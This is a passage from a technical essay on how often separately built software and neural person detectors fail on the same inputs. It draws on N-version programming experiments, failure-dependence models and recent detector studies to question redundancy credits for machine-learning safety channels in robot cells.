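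Three projects on recognising people near machines claim no redundancy credit for two learned channels, although two of them combine several detectors. Kurzidem and colleagues watch a robot arm with three ceiling cameras, so that one camera may see a person hidden from another. They run publicly available neural detectors and add a motion detector that uses no AI as a fallback for unusual postures and clothing. Their target is PL b, which a single channel can reach.

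On a deliberately difficult test set, the neural part of the system missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. The project then calculates what would happen if the robot stopped whenever any of several consecutive frames showed a person:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004.

This is below 10⁻⁵, the hourly limit for PL b, and eight frames would not be enough. But the calculation compares a miss rate per frame with a failure rate per hour, and it assumes that the frames are statistically independent. Kurzidem and colleagues state this assumption and say it amounts to having no systematic errors. Their examples of missed people include someone bending down to tie a shoe and someone mostly hidden behind a box. Both situations can last for many frames, so the frames are unlikely to be independent in the cases that matter most.

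The motion detector is a more convincing second check because gaps in the training photographs cannot affect it. However, it can miss someone who keeps still, and it reacts to moving vehicles, which the robot is meant to ignore. The white paper does not report how many of the 1,897 missed people the motion detector found. That number would be the best measure of the combination's value.

*KoARob* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif) describes a system from the University of Augsburg with more variety among its networks. A robot lifts returned parcels onto a table, where a worker checks them in view of five stereo cameras. Three networks estimate the positions of the worker's joints. One first draws a box around the person and then looks for joints inside it, so it may miss the whole person if only a few joints are visible. Another finds the person and the joints in a single step. The third finds joints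 first and uses the cameras' depth images to measure their distance, so it can locate someone whom only one camera can see.

On 1,100 labelled images of ten people, the first two networks found 99.6% and 99.3% of the people to within half a metre, and the third found all of them. None of the three placed every joint within half a metre, so the project tried two ways of combining them. The first was to stop the robot whenever the networks disagreed, which would have stopped it in 21% of the images. The second was to keep the robot clear of every joint position that any network predicted. Every real joint lay within 30 centimetres of a predicted position, but about 12% of the predicted positions were more than half a metre from any real joint.

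Even so, Bermuth and colleagues rate the system as Category B, the lowest. The outputs of the three networks merge into a single channel, and one small computer checks the distance between worker and robot. The built-in tests detect less than 60% of dangerous failures. Because the hardware is not redundant, a single cause can defeat the safety function despite the different networks. The same can happen in the robot cell, where the redundant hardware may run very similar networks.

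Bermuth and colleagues also accept that unusual clothing, poor lighting and severe occlusion would affect all three networks. They propose to control these conditions by having the employer specify work clothes and the developer arrange the lamps and cameras. This is sensible, and probably easier than proving that the networks fail independently. Their certification plan, which calls for much longer testing to demonstrate an MTTFD of at least three years, is less convincing. Three years without a missed person would be useful evidence about the detectors but would not establish an MTTFD, which covers only component failures.

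Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson's thesis describes a system they developed with the Swedish research institute RISE. It uses a single network for a different task, recognising authorised workers from a camera at a gate, where the dangerous error is to admit somebody else. They trained the network on 1,800 images of three people and an "unknown" class, and its best version correctly classified about 97% of images from the same collection. Separate logic unlocks the gate only if the network classifies the person as authorised with at least 95% confidence.

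This logic is not a second channel, because its only information about the visitor comes from the network. The thesis acknowledges that such a network may assign high confidence to a stranger, and that the system lacks redundancy, fault diagnostics and independent monitoring. Without fault diagnostics, its single channel would generally be limited to PL b, one grade below the PL c that the thesis assigns to the gate.

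### Who must approve a learned safety component?

From January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will restrict who may decide such questions. Manufacturers will not be able to certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" themselves. They must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. It may examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit individually.

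Whether this covers the robot cell is debatable, because the weights of its detectors do not change after installation. "Self-evolving" could mean only systems that go on learning, or any system whose behaviour came from training. Even on the narrower reading, the supplier might not be able to certify the detectors itself, because the Regulation also lists protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may certify these themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (standards that the EU recognises for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. It would be hard to argue that the standards do so for a neural detector while the software clause of ISO 13849-1 leaves out the requirements specific to AI.

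The Regulation also requires some control systems with self-evolving behaviour to allow recording of their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. In the robot cell, the record would show each time one detector reported a worker and the other did not, but if both missed a worker, the record would be the same as if no one were there.

A notified body would still have to judge whether the two networks are independent enough, and the Regulation sets no limit on how many misses they may share. To apply the combination rule from IEC 61508-2, the body would need evidence about how separately built software behaves on the same difficult inputs.

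## Why do separately built versions fail on the same inputs?

Software engineers were asking whether separately built systems fail together long before neural person detectors existed. In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system runs all the programs and compares their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that cost was a major obstacle until language models made extra versions cheap. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions early uses in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs, and in Swedish State Railways signals near Gothenburg, which turned red whenever two programs disagreed. The builders hoped that different teams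 would make different mistakes, so that their programs would rarely fail on the same input.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written programs fail independently, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard even when they work alone. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already run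 on several million cases.

The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 tests would be expected to have multiple failures. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

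Their counts also show how much the pairs differed. Each pair in this table combines a program from Virginia with one from California.

| Programs | Failures of the first | Failures of the second | Joint failures | Expected if independent | Share of the first's failures that the second shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 | 100% |
| 7 and 12 | 71 | 427 | 71 | 0.03 | 100% |
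| 3 and 20 | 2,297 | 936 | 325 | 2 | 14% |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 | 9,656 | 15 | 11 | 1.3% |
| 7 and 22 | 71 | 9,656 | 0 | 0.7 | 0% |

Pairing program 8 with program 20 would have given no benefit over using program 8 alone, but programs 6 and 22 failed almost as if they were independent. Nobody could have distinguished these pairs by how the students worked, since they all followed the same rules.

The robot cell needs only one of its two channels to work, so the comparable figure is how often both programs in a pair fail. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, both failed on about 13 tests in a million, compared with about 0.4 if failures had been independent. Adding the second program cut failures roughly 54-fold, but a designer who multiplied the failure rates would have expected about 1,900-fold. The average shared fraction is 1.8%. This is close to the 2% that machinery designers assume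 for hardware, but only by coincidence, and it would be a poor guide to any one pair in the table.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misconception. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. One program failed 231 times and another only 37 times because their surrounding algorithms differed. The first program failed on all 37 inputs that caused the second to fail. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry and found nothing wrong with the specification.

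Other programs failed together for reasons that looked unrelated, with faults in different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Shared failures from seemingly unrelated faults are more relevant to neural detectors, because two networks have no lines of code in which anyone could find the same mistake, but they can still get the same images wrong.

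### The critics and the reply

The experiment annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. After nearly five years of their criticism, Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and Michael Lyu, his colleague at UCLA, pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a redundant system breaks down when its versions fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Avizienis and Lyu had not published failure rates or tested for independence, so their results could not contradict the earlier ones. Knight and Leveson's reply seems to me only partly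 right in practice but fully right statistically, because independence is a property of failures.

 A team that finds few identical faults has some reason for optimism, but it still has to count how often its versions fail together.

The critics also called the programming casual. They objected that the specification ran to six pages, while UCLA's ran to 64, that the programmers were students on a course, and that 200 tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs first, and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment. The students' programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, while an earlier UCLA experiment had reported 0.27, on inputs that may have been deliberately hard. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's longer specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left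 the teams less room to differ. More testing might not have helped much. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults behind joint failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Student programs of a few hundred lines of Pascal are weak evidence about industrial software, and Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. A replication is stronger evidence than either side's arguments. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. On 921,000 inputs, the programs' failures were again not independent. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs,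 and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 0.02%.

A second version can still be worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in their review of the theory, *Modelling software design diversity*, that groups of three programs in the original experiment were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

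### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if their developers share nothing except the problem. Their model covers all the versions that developers might produce from one specification, and θ(x) is the share of those versions that fail on input x. An input with a high θ is hard, meaning that many developers get it wrong.

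For detectors, the population is every network the supplier could have trained with different starting weights or a different selection of photographs. Each trained network either misses the person in a given image or does not, so the randomness comes only from which network the supplier happened to get.

Now draw two versions independently and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the chance of a joint failure on a random input, average this over the inputs as they occur in use:

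P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step uses the definition of variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The first term, (mean of θ)², is what a designer gets by multiplying the two failure rates. Variance cannot be negative, so the pair's joint failure rate is on average at least that product, and equals it only if θ is the same for practically every input.

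Suppose that 1% of demands on the robot cell involve someone crouching in shadow, that half of all possible networks miss such a person, and that no network misses anyone else. Then

mean of θ = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

(mean of θ)² = 0.000025

mean of θ² = 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

variance of θ = 0.0025 − 0.000025 = 0.002475.

Each detector misses 5,000 people in a million. If they failed independently, both would miss the same person 25 times in a million, but this actually happens 2,500 times, a hundred times as often. If the networks also missed 1 in 10,000 of the other people, joint misses would rise by only about one per hundred million people.

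Nothing links the two networks in this example. Once we know that the worker is crouching in shadow, a miss by A says nothing more about B. But an assessor who knows only that A missed somebody can infer that the person was crouching, and B misses half of those. Dividing the joint probability by the mean gives the shared-miss fraction directly:

P(B misses, given that A missed) = mean of θ + (variance of θ) / (mean of θ) = 0.005 + 0.495 = 0.5.

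A third detector from the same population would only halve the misses again, to 1,250 in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee show that dependence between failures comes only from variation in θ across inputs, however rare the failures are. In their example, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 for independent coins. A hard input for software is a far more extreme condition than either of these. In Knight and Leveson's data, the mean of θ was about 0.0007 and the mean of θ² about 0.000013, so the variance of θ accounts for roughly 96% of the joint failures.

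The model has limits as a tool for assessors. It describes the average over all pairs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse, as programs 7 and 22 did. Estimating θ also takes many versions. No software project can afford that, but a supplier can train thirty networks far more cheaply than it can hire thirty teams. An assessor cannot assume that θ is nearly constant, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at extremely high levels of reliability, and that the arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

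Hardware behaves similarly. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes Hughes's 1987 model, in which operating environments vary in how much they stress a component. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. The beta factor expresses this effect as a single number. Littlewood cites a 1981 guide that drew on data for beta factors between 7% and 40%, well above the 2% in the machinery standard, though he calls the data scanty.

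### Developing the versions differently

So far both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two development methods, which might use different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

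The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two versions would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of demands involve a person crouching in shadow and another 1% involve a person standing in glare. Networks built by method A miss half the people in shadow, networks built by method B miss half the people in glare, and neither misses anyone else. Each detector misses 5,000 people in a million, but a pair with one from each method misses none. If their failures were independent, the pair would be expected to miss 25.

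Such a clean division is hard to achieve. Suppose instead that method A misses 40% of the people in shadow and 10% of those in glare, and method B the reverse. The pair then misses 800 people in a million. That is less than half the 1,700 that two networks from method A would miss, but 32 times what the pair would miss if their failures were independent. The covariance stays positive because both methods find everybody in the other 98% of demands, so anyone that one method misses is in shadow or glare, where the other is also more likely to fail. If each method's total number of misses stays the same, the covariance turns negative only when each misses fewer than about 1 in 400 of the people in the condition the other handles worse.

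Negative covariance has been found once. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of programs. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another, where researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application.

Forcing the versions to differ can help even when the covariance is positive. If two methods are equally good, a pair with one version from each is less likely to fail together than two versions from the same method, unless the methods' difficulty functions are identical. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that method B may be so unreliable that an A–B pair fails together more often than two versions from method A, even though B's failures are mostly on other inputs.

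### From correlation to shared misses

Researchers often report the error correlation ρ between two classifiers, while an assessor needs the shared-miss fraction. Converting one into the other takes a few lines. Let each detector miss a person with probability p. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the Pearson correlation between "A misses" and "B misses" is

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

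Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

and dividing by p gives

shared-miss fraction = ρ(1 − p) + p.

When misses are rare, the fraction of one detector's misses that the other shares is almost equal to the correlation. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.3, it is 30.07%. At this miss rate, even a correlation of 0.02, which many fields would consider negligible, makes joint misses about 21 times as frequent as they would be if the detectors failed independently. Carrying over the 2% beta factor gave the same increase.

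The shared-miss fraction and the correlation diverge when misses are common. On the hard test set that Kurzidem and colleagues used, the neural part of their system missed about 25% of people. Two detectors with that miss rate would share 25% of their misses by chance if they were independent. If they shared 40%, their correlation would be only 0.2.

The formula holds only when the miss rates are equal. If they differ, the fraction of shared failures depends on which program's failures are counted. Program 20 failed every test that program 8 failed, so it could never make up for a failure of program 8. Program 8 failed only 35% of the tests that program 20 failed and gave the right answer on the rest. An assessor who saw only the correlation between their failures, about 0.59, would miss this difference.

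### The fraction changes with the inputs

Every mean, variance and correlation above is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Changing these frequencies changes the results, even if both versions stay the same.

In this example, the pair of detectors stays fixed. Each detector misses 1 person in 10,000 among ordinary demands and half of the people crouching in shadow. Within each group, one detector's misses are independent of the other's. The table shows what happens as crouching in shadow becomes more common.

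| Share of demands with someone crouching in shadow | Misses per million, each detector | Misses per million, both | Shared-miss fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 150 | 25 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 250 | 42% |
| 1% | 5,099 | 2,500 | 49% |

A supplier who tests the pair in a bright, tidy hall could truthfully report a shared-miss fraction of 0.01%. In a foundry where one demand in a thousand involves someone reaching under the table for a dropped bolt, the same pair would share 42% of its misses. Even within one cell, the fraction could change when a lamp fails or the night shift clears jams differently. The figure depends on the mix of demands as well as on the two detectors, so it means little without a description of that mix. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about a single program, whose reliability can vary considerably between installations.

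Improving the detectors can also change the fraction of misses they share. Littlewood questions whether the beta factor stays constant as components get better. Some engineers argue that the techniques that improve a channel also remove the faults it shares with the other, but he finds little hard evidence either way. Suppose each detector misses 1,000 people in a million, including 20 that both miss. The supplier adds many photographs of ordinary scenes to the training data, which eliminates nine in ten of the unshared misses and none of the shared ones. Each detector now misses 118 people, but the pair still misses 20, so the shared fraction has risen from 2% to 17%.

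These calculations all assume that demands arise from ordinary work. Someone trying to reach the robot undetected could look for a demand that both detectors miss and repeat it on every visit. The shared-miss fraction for those visits would then be 100%.

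## How often do separately trained networks fail on the same images?

Networks trained on entirely different images can still make most of their mistakes on the same test images. Researchers have measured this overlap with handwritten letters, small photographs, silhouettes and simulated traffic, none of them designed to fool a network. The results give a rough idea of what to expect in the robot cell, but none comes from a workshop and only a few involve detectors.

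### Separate data, separate networks

In an early test, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*) asked whether redundant networks could reduce the huge amount of test data needed to prove that an automated car drives safely. This would work only if the networks failed almost independently. The researchers tested networks on two public image collections, using handwritten letters in 26 classes from EMNIST and small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes from CIFAR10. A network failed on an image if it picked the wrong class.

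Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks, varying whether the two networks had the same training images, architecture, and method for generating random starting weights. Different training sets had no images in common, and different architectures meant that one network had an extra layer. The team ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

When the networks shared their training images, the error correlation was 0.71 on EMNIST and 0.73 to 0.74 on CIFAR10. With separate images it fell to 0.57 or 0.58 on EMNIST and 0.65 or 0.66 on CIFAR10. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Statistical tests rejected independence for all eight combinations.

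The table compares pairs of networks that had everything in common with pairs that had nothing in common. The last three columns are calculated from the published correlations and accuracies, assuming both networks in a pair are wrong equally often.

| Images | What the pair shares | Error correlation | Each network wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Shared fraction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
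| EMNIST | Data, architecture, starting recipe | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% | 74% |
| EMNIST | Nothing | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 62% |
| CIFAR10 | Data, architecture, starting recipe | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22.3% | 7.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR10 | Nothing | 0.65 | 33.7% | 25.9% | 11.4% | 77% |

The lower correlation did not make the pairs safer. On EMNIST, both networks failed on the same image equally often whether they trained on shared or separate data. On CIFAR10, the pair trained on separate data failed together more often because each network made more mistakes. It is unclear why, because Gottschalk and colleagues state that every network trained on half of the available images, which should have prevented a disadvantage. Some of the drop in correlation may come from the extra mistakes rather than the different data.

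They also looked at whether the correlation remains among images of similar difficulty. If varying difficulty were the whole explanation, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, errors on equally hard images should be independent. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible classes and is high when the network is unsure. In the group with the highest entropy, the correlation for pairs of networks with nothing in common fell but was still 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR10. Entropy is only a rough measure of difficulty, so the remaining correlation doesn't refute the model.

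When the networks were confident, the correlation was close to 1, so if one was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Some of these images may be mislabeled, which would make any good network look wrong. But if person detectors behave the same way, the misses they share most often will be those where both confidently report an empty floor, and neither confidence score will indicate a problem.

### Training networks to disagree

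Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to reduce the correlation directly by adding a penalty, weighted by λ, during training. When one network misclassified a training image, the penalty increased with the probability the other network assigned to the same wrong class.

On EMNIST, a mild penalty (λ = 7.5) reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. Stronger penalties did more harm than good. At λ = 200, the correlation was below 0.3, still too high for independence, and the average accuracy of the individual networks had dropped from over 91% to about 72%.

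Groups of five networks showed the same trade-off. After ordinary training, their average correlation was 0.67, and at least one of the five was right on 96% of images. Five independent networks of similar accuracy would all be wrong on about six images per million, but these five were all wrong on about 40,000 per million. A penalty of λ = 10 raised the share of images that at least one network got right from 96% to 97%. At λ = 100, the average correlation fell to 0.43, but that share also fell, to 93%. Three of the five networks then classified no more than 60% of images correctly. Another kind of penalty pushed correlations below zero and improved the group even less.

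A supplier could therefore report a low error correlation simply because one of its detectors is bad. A bad detector is much less likely to lower the number of people both detectors miss.

Giving each network a different view reduced the correlation far more. The 3D-MNIST dataset stores handwritten digits as three-dimensional clouds of points. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated the digits to five angles, flattened them into pictures and gave each network one view. The average correlation was 0.24 without any penalty, and adding one didn't help further. The individual networks classified 70% to 82% of the digits correctly, but at least one of the five was right on 97%. All five were therefore wrong on about 30 digits in 1,000, whereas independent networks with the same accuracies would all be wrong on about 1 in 1,000.

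This is encouraging for a cell with cameras on different sides, although a rotated digit is a crude stand-in for a worker behind a pallet. Gottschalk and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and not directly applicable to physically different sensors, such as cameras and radar.

### Seven detectors on a simulated road

The closest study to the robot cell, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), tests object detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them. Nagao and Machida ran seven detectors on 2,000 street images from a camera at the front of a simulated car. The images came from CARLA, a driving simulator that tracks the position of every object and can therefore supply the correct answers. Three of the detectors, YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, belong to one family. The others, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD, have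 different designs.

Nagao and Machida score all 21 possible pairs with two new measures, Cov_OD and Cer_OD. For each image, they list every real object and every false alarm from either detector. Cov_OD is 1 minus the fraction of this list that both detectors got wrong, averaged over all images. It is the best result that any rule for combining the two detectors could achieve. Cer_OD is the worst result, calculated the same way from the fraction that at least one detector got wrong.

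The paper does not give the share of errors that two detectors have in common, but it can be calculated from these measures. Let C = 1 − Cov_OD, the part both got wrong, and U = 1 − Cer_OD, the part at least one got wrong. Adding the two detectors' error rates counts the shared errors twice, so the sum is C + U and the average error rate is (C + U)/2. The shared fraction is therefore

C ÷ ((C + U)/2) = 2C/(C + U).

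For FCOS with SSD, Cov_OD is 0.9294 and Cer_OD is 0.6780, which gives 2 × 0.0706 / (0.0706 + 0.3220), or about 0.36. The table shows six of the 21 pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, and the correlation assumes the two detectors have equal error rates.

| Pair | Both wrong (C) | At least one wrong (U) | Shared fraction of errors | Approximate error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
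| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 36% | 0.20 |
| FCOS and YOLOv11n | 7.2% | 27.9% | 41% | 0.28 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 25.1% | 51% | 0.42 |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 23.9% | 59% | 0.51 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 27.5% | 72% | 0.64 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 77% | 0.72 |

On average, the 21 pairs share 56% of their errors. These detectors are wrong about a fifth of the time, so an independent pair would share roughly 20% by chance. FCOS and SSD are the only pair that shares less than 40%.

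Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures cover each other's errors better. This is true on average, and the three YOLO models share the most errors, at 74% to 77%. But SSD, which has a different design, still shares 67% to 72% of its errors with them. An assessor relying on descriptions of the architectures would have expected SSD to complement YOLOv8n as well as it complements FCOS.

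Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD reduced the share of the list that every detector got wrong only from 7.1% to 5.4%, so RT-DETR repeated about three-quarters of the errors that FCOS and SSD shared. Five detectors of different designs were all wrong on 4.4% of the list, whereas five independent detectors with error rates of 20% would all be wrong on about 0.03%.

The study also ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on several cameras. With two cameras 30 centimetres apart, the same formula gives a shared fraction of about 80%. Adding four more cameras with YOLOv8n raised Cov_OD to 0.903, about the same as adding RT-DETR on the central camera alone (0.904). However, the five cameras spanned only 1.2 metres, and cameras on opposite sides of a robot cell would differ much more in what they could see.

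These fractions count false alarms as well as misses, so they don't measure how many misses two detectors share. Two detectors probably raise false alarms in the same place less often than they miss the same object. If so, they share a larger fraction of their misses than the table suggests. Other features of the scoring could make the fractions too high or too low. The errors cover all kinds of objects, not only people. A detector's box also has to match the true one closely to count as correct, so a badly drawn box around a worker would count as an error even though it might well stop the robot. Because every image has equal weight, one missed object affects the result more in a nearly empty scene than in a crowded one.

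The training data also matter, but Nagao and Machida do not name them. If several detectors learned from the same public photographs, training them on separate data might have reduced the overlap. Nagao and Machida caution that a simulator and seven models may not represent other settings. The results make a shared fraction of 2% look very optimistic for two cameras with similar networks, but an assessor cannot derive a replacement figure from them.

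### Networks resemble each other more than they resemble people

Vision researchers have a measure of their own for shared mistakes, called error consistency. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, start from the share of images on which two classifiers are either both right or both wrong. They subtract the share expected by chance and rescale the result:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

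κ is 0 when errors coincide as often as chance predicts and 1 when both classifiers fail on exactly the same images. If each classifier is wrong with probability p, the expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)² and the observed agreement is 1 − 2p + 2P(both wrong). Substituting these into the definition of κ gives the Pearson correlation between the errors. Published κ values for two detectors with equal miss rates are therefore also error correlations.

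Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading of κ. Suppose one classifier copies the other's answer with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If both are equally accurate, κ is the probability of copying. The beta factor splits hardware failures into shared and independent ones in almost the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They ran three experiments, using line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. These images are much stranger than anything a factory camera would see, but nobody designed them to fool a particular network. In all three experiments, different networks failed on the same images more consistently than different people did, regardless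 of the networks' architecture. In two of the three, the overlap between the networks' errors and people's errors was close to chance.

An engineer choosing test scenes may include the ones that look difficult to her and skip the ones that look easy. If networks fail on different scenes from the ones people find hard, she may skip scenes in which both detectors fail.

Other studies tried to make networks' errors more different, with mixed success. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) compared ordinary networks with ones that learned without human labels, and found that networks of different kinds shared errors as much as networks of the same kind. Changing the training images made more difference. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two networks with the same architecture, one trained on photographs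 and the other on stylised versions of them, generally shared fewer errors than two networks with different architectures that were both trained on the photographs. The difference was small for silhouettes. The suggested explanation is that any sufficiently flexible network will find the same shortcuts in a given set of images.

A more radical change is to use an image generator as a classifier. According to *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), such systems make errors more like people's than ordinary classifiers do, while ordinary classifiers make errors similar to one another's. This makes generative classifiers interesting candidates for a second channel, but the comparison used images with conflicting shapes and textures, not images of people near machines.

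Starting both detectors from the same public network makes them more likely to fail on the same images. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how errors in such a foundation model carry over to the models developers derive from it.

Measurements of κ are uncertain. Klein and colleagues show that the confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide even with 400 test images, and that many published differences between vision models are too small to be statistically significant. Small tests of very accurate classifiers also tend to underestimate κ, because κ is zero whenever one of the two classifiers makes no mistakes in the sample. Two good person detectors could therefore appear independent simply because the test contained hardly any misses.

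### Which people would both detectors miss?

A direct way to find out is to label every person in a set of images and sort the people into four groups: those found by both detectors, only by detector A, only by detector B, or by neither. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) proposes this method for objects of any kind. The shared-miss fraction for detector A is the number of people neither detector found divided by the number A missed.

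They tried the method on two detectors with different internal networks, using a standard collection of 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The weaker detector still found some objects that the stronger one missed, so it could have contributed something as a second channel. Theodoridis and colleagues also added random noise to the images and ran another detector on both versions. The noise mostly hurt detection, but the detector found some objects in the noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones. Some misses are evidently close to the detection threshold, so a slightly different picture from a second camera might turn them into detections.

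Published analyses of missed pedestrians seem mostly to examine one detector at a time, so they can identify people who are hard to detect but can't show how often two detectors miss the same person. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by cause and found that small and partly hidden people were a major difficulty. *Repulsion Loss* (2017) attributes about 60% of one detector's misses to occlusion, where something hides part of the person. Occluded people were most often hidden by other pedestrians. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) also mentions people cut off by the image edge and people with unusual proportions.

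The detectors in these studies are old, but occlusion is still a concern. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) categorizes missed pedestrians by form of occlusion. According to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, researchers usually evaluated detectors on a subset containing only unoccluded pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. Two detectors could both miss every partly hidden person without affecting their scores on that subset.

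In the robot cell, people should rarely appear too small to detect because the cameras are only a few metres away, but other difficulties may be more common than on a street. A worker who crouches to pick up a bolt looks wide and low, whereas most pedestrians in photographs are tall and narrow. A pallet may hide everything but her helmet and one shoulder. Someone who leans in from outside the zone may appear only as an arm at the edge of the picture, and the robot would hit that arm first.

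In some of these scenes, such as when a lamp fails or low sun shines straight into the lens, the image may not contain enough detail for any network to recognise a person. Whether both channels then fail depends mainly on the cameras. Sun shining into one camera may not affect another facing the opposite way, but a corner left dark by a failed lamp is dark for both. A pallet hides a worker from both cameras only if they view the worker from similar directions or something else blocks the second view.

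In other scenes the person is clearly visible but looks unlike the people in the training photographs. Examples include a welder in a mask and leather apron and a technician lying on his back under the table. A second camera angle may help a little, but both detectors will probably miss these people if neither network was trained on enough similar examples. The worker in grey overalls who crouches in the shadow combines both problems, because the image contains little detail and her posture is unusual.

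Even clothing meant to make people visible can cause trouble for automatic braking. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Its researchers drove three 2023 car models, a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru, at 25 miles per hour in the dark towards a dummy crossing the road, and varied the dummy's clothing and the road lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, like those on road workers' clothes, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down. The Subaru stopped in nearly every trial.

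The cars' braking systems can be compared as if each were a detector. The low-beam tests covered twelve combinations of clothing and lighting. Averaged over the trials, the Honda's speed reduction was zero in eight combinations and the Mazda's in three. Those three all involved reflective strips, and the Honda also failed completely in them. Adding the Honda system to the Mazda would therefore have given no protection where the Mazda failed completely, whereas the Subaru system would have prevented the collision in two of the three combinations and slowed the car by more than 80% in the third. Twelve combinations are far too few for a general estimate, and the tests measured whole braking systems, which may differ in much more than their detectors. IIHS says it is not clear why the strips caused problems.

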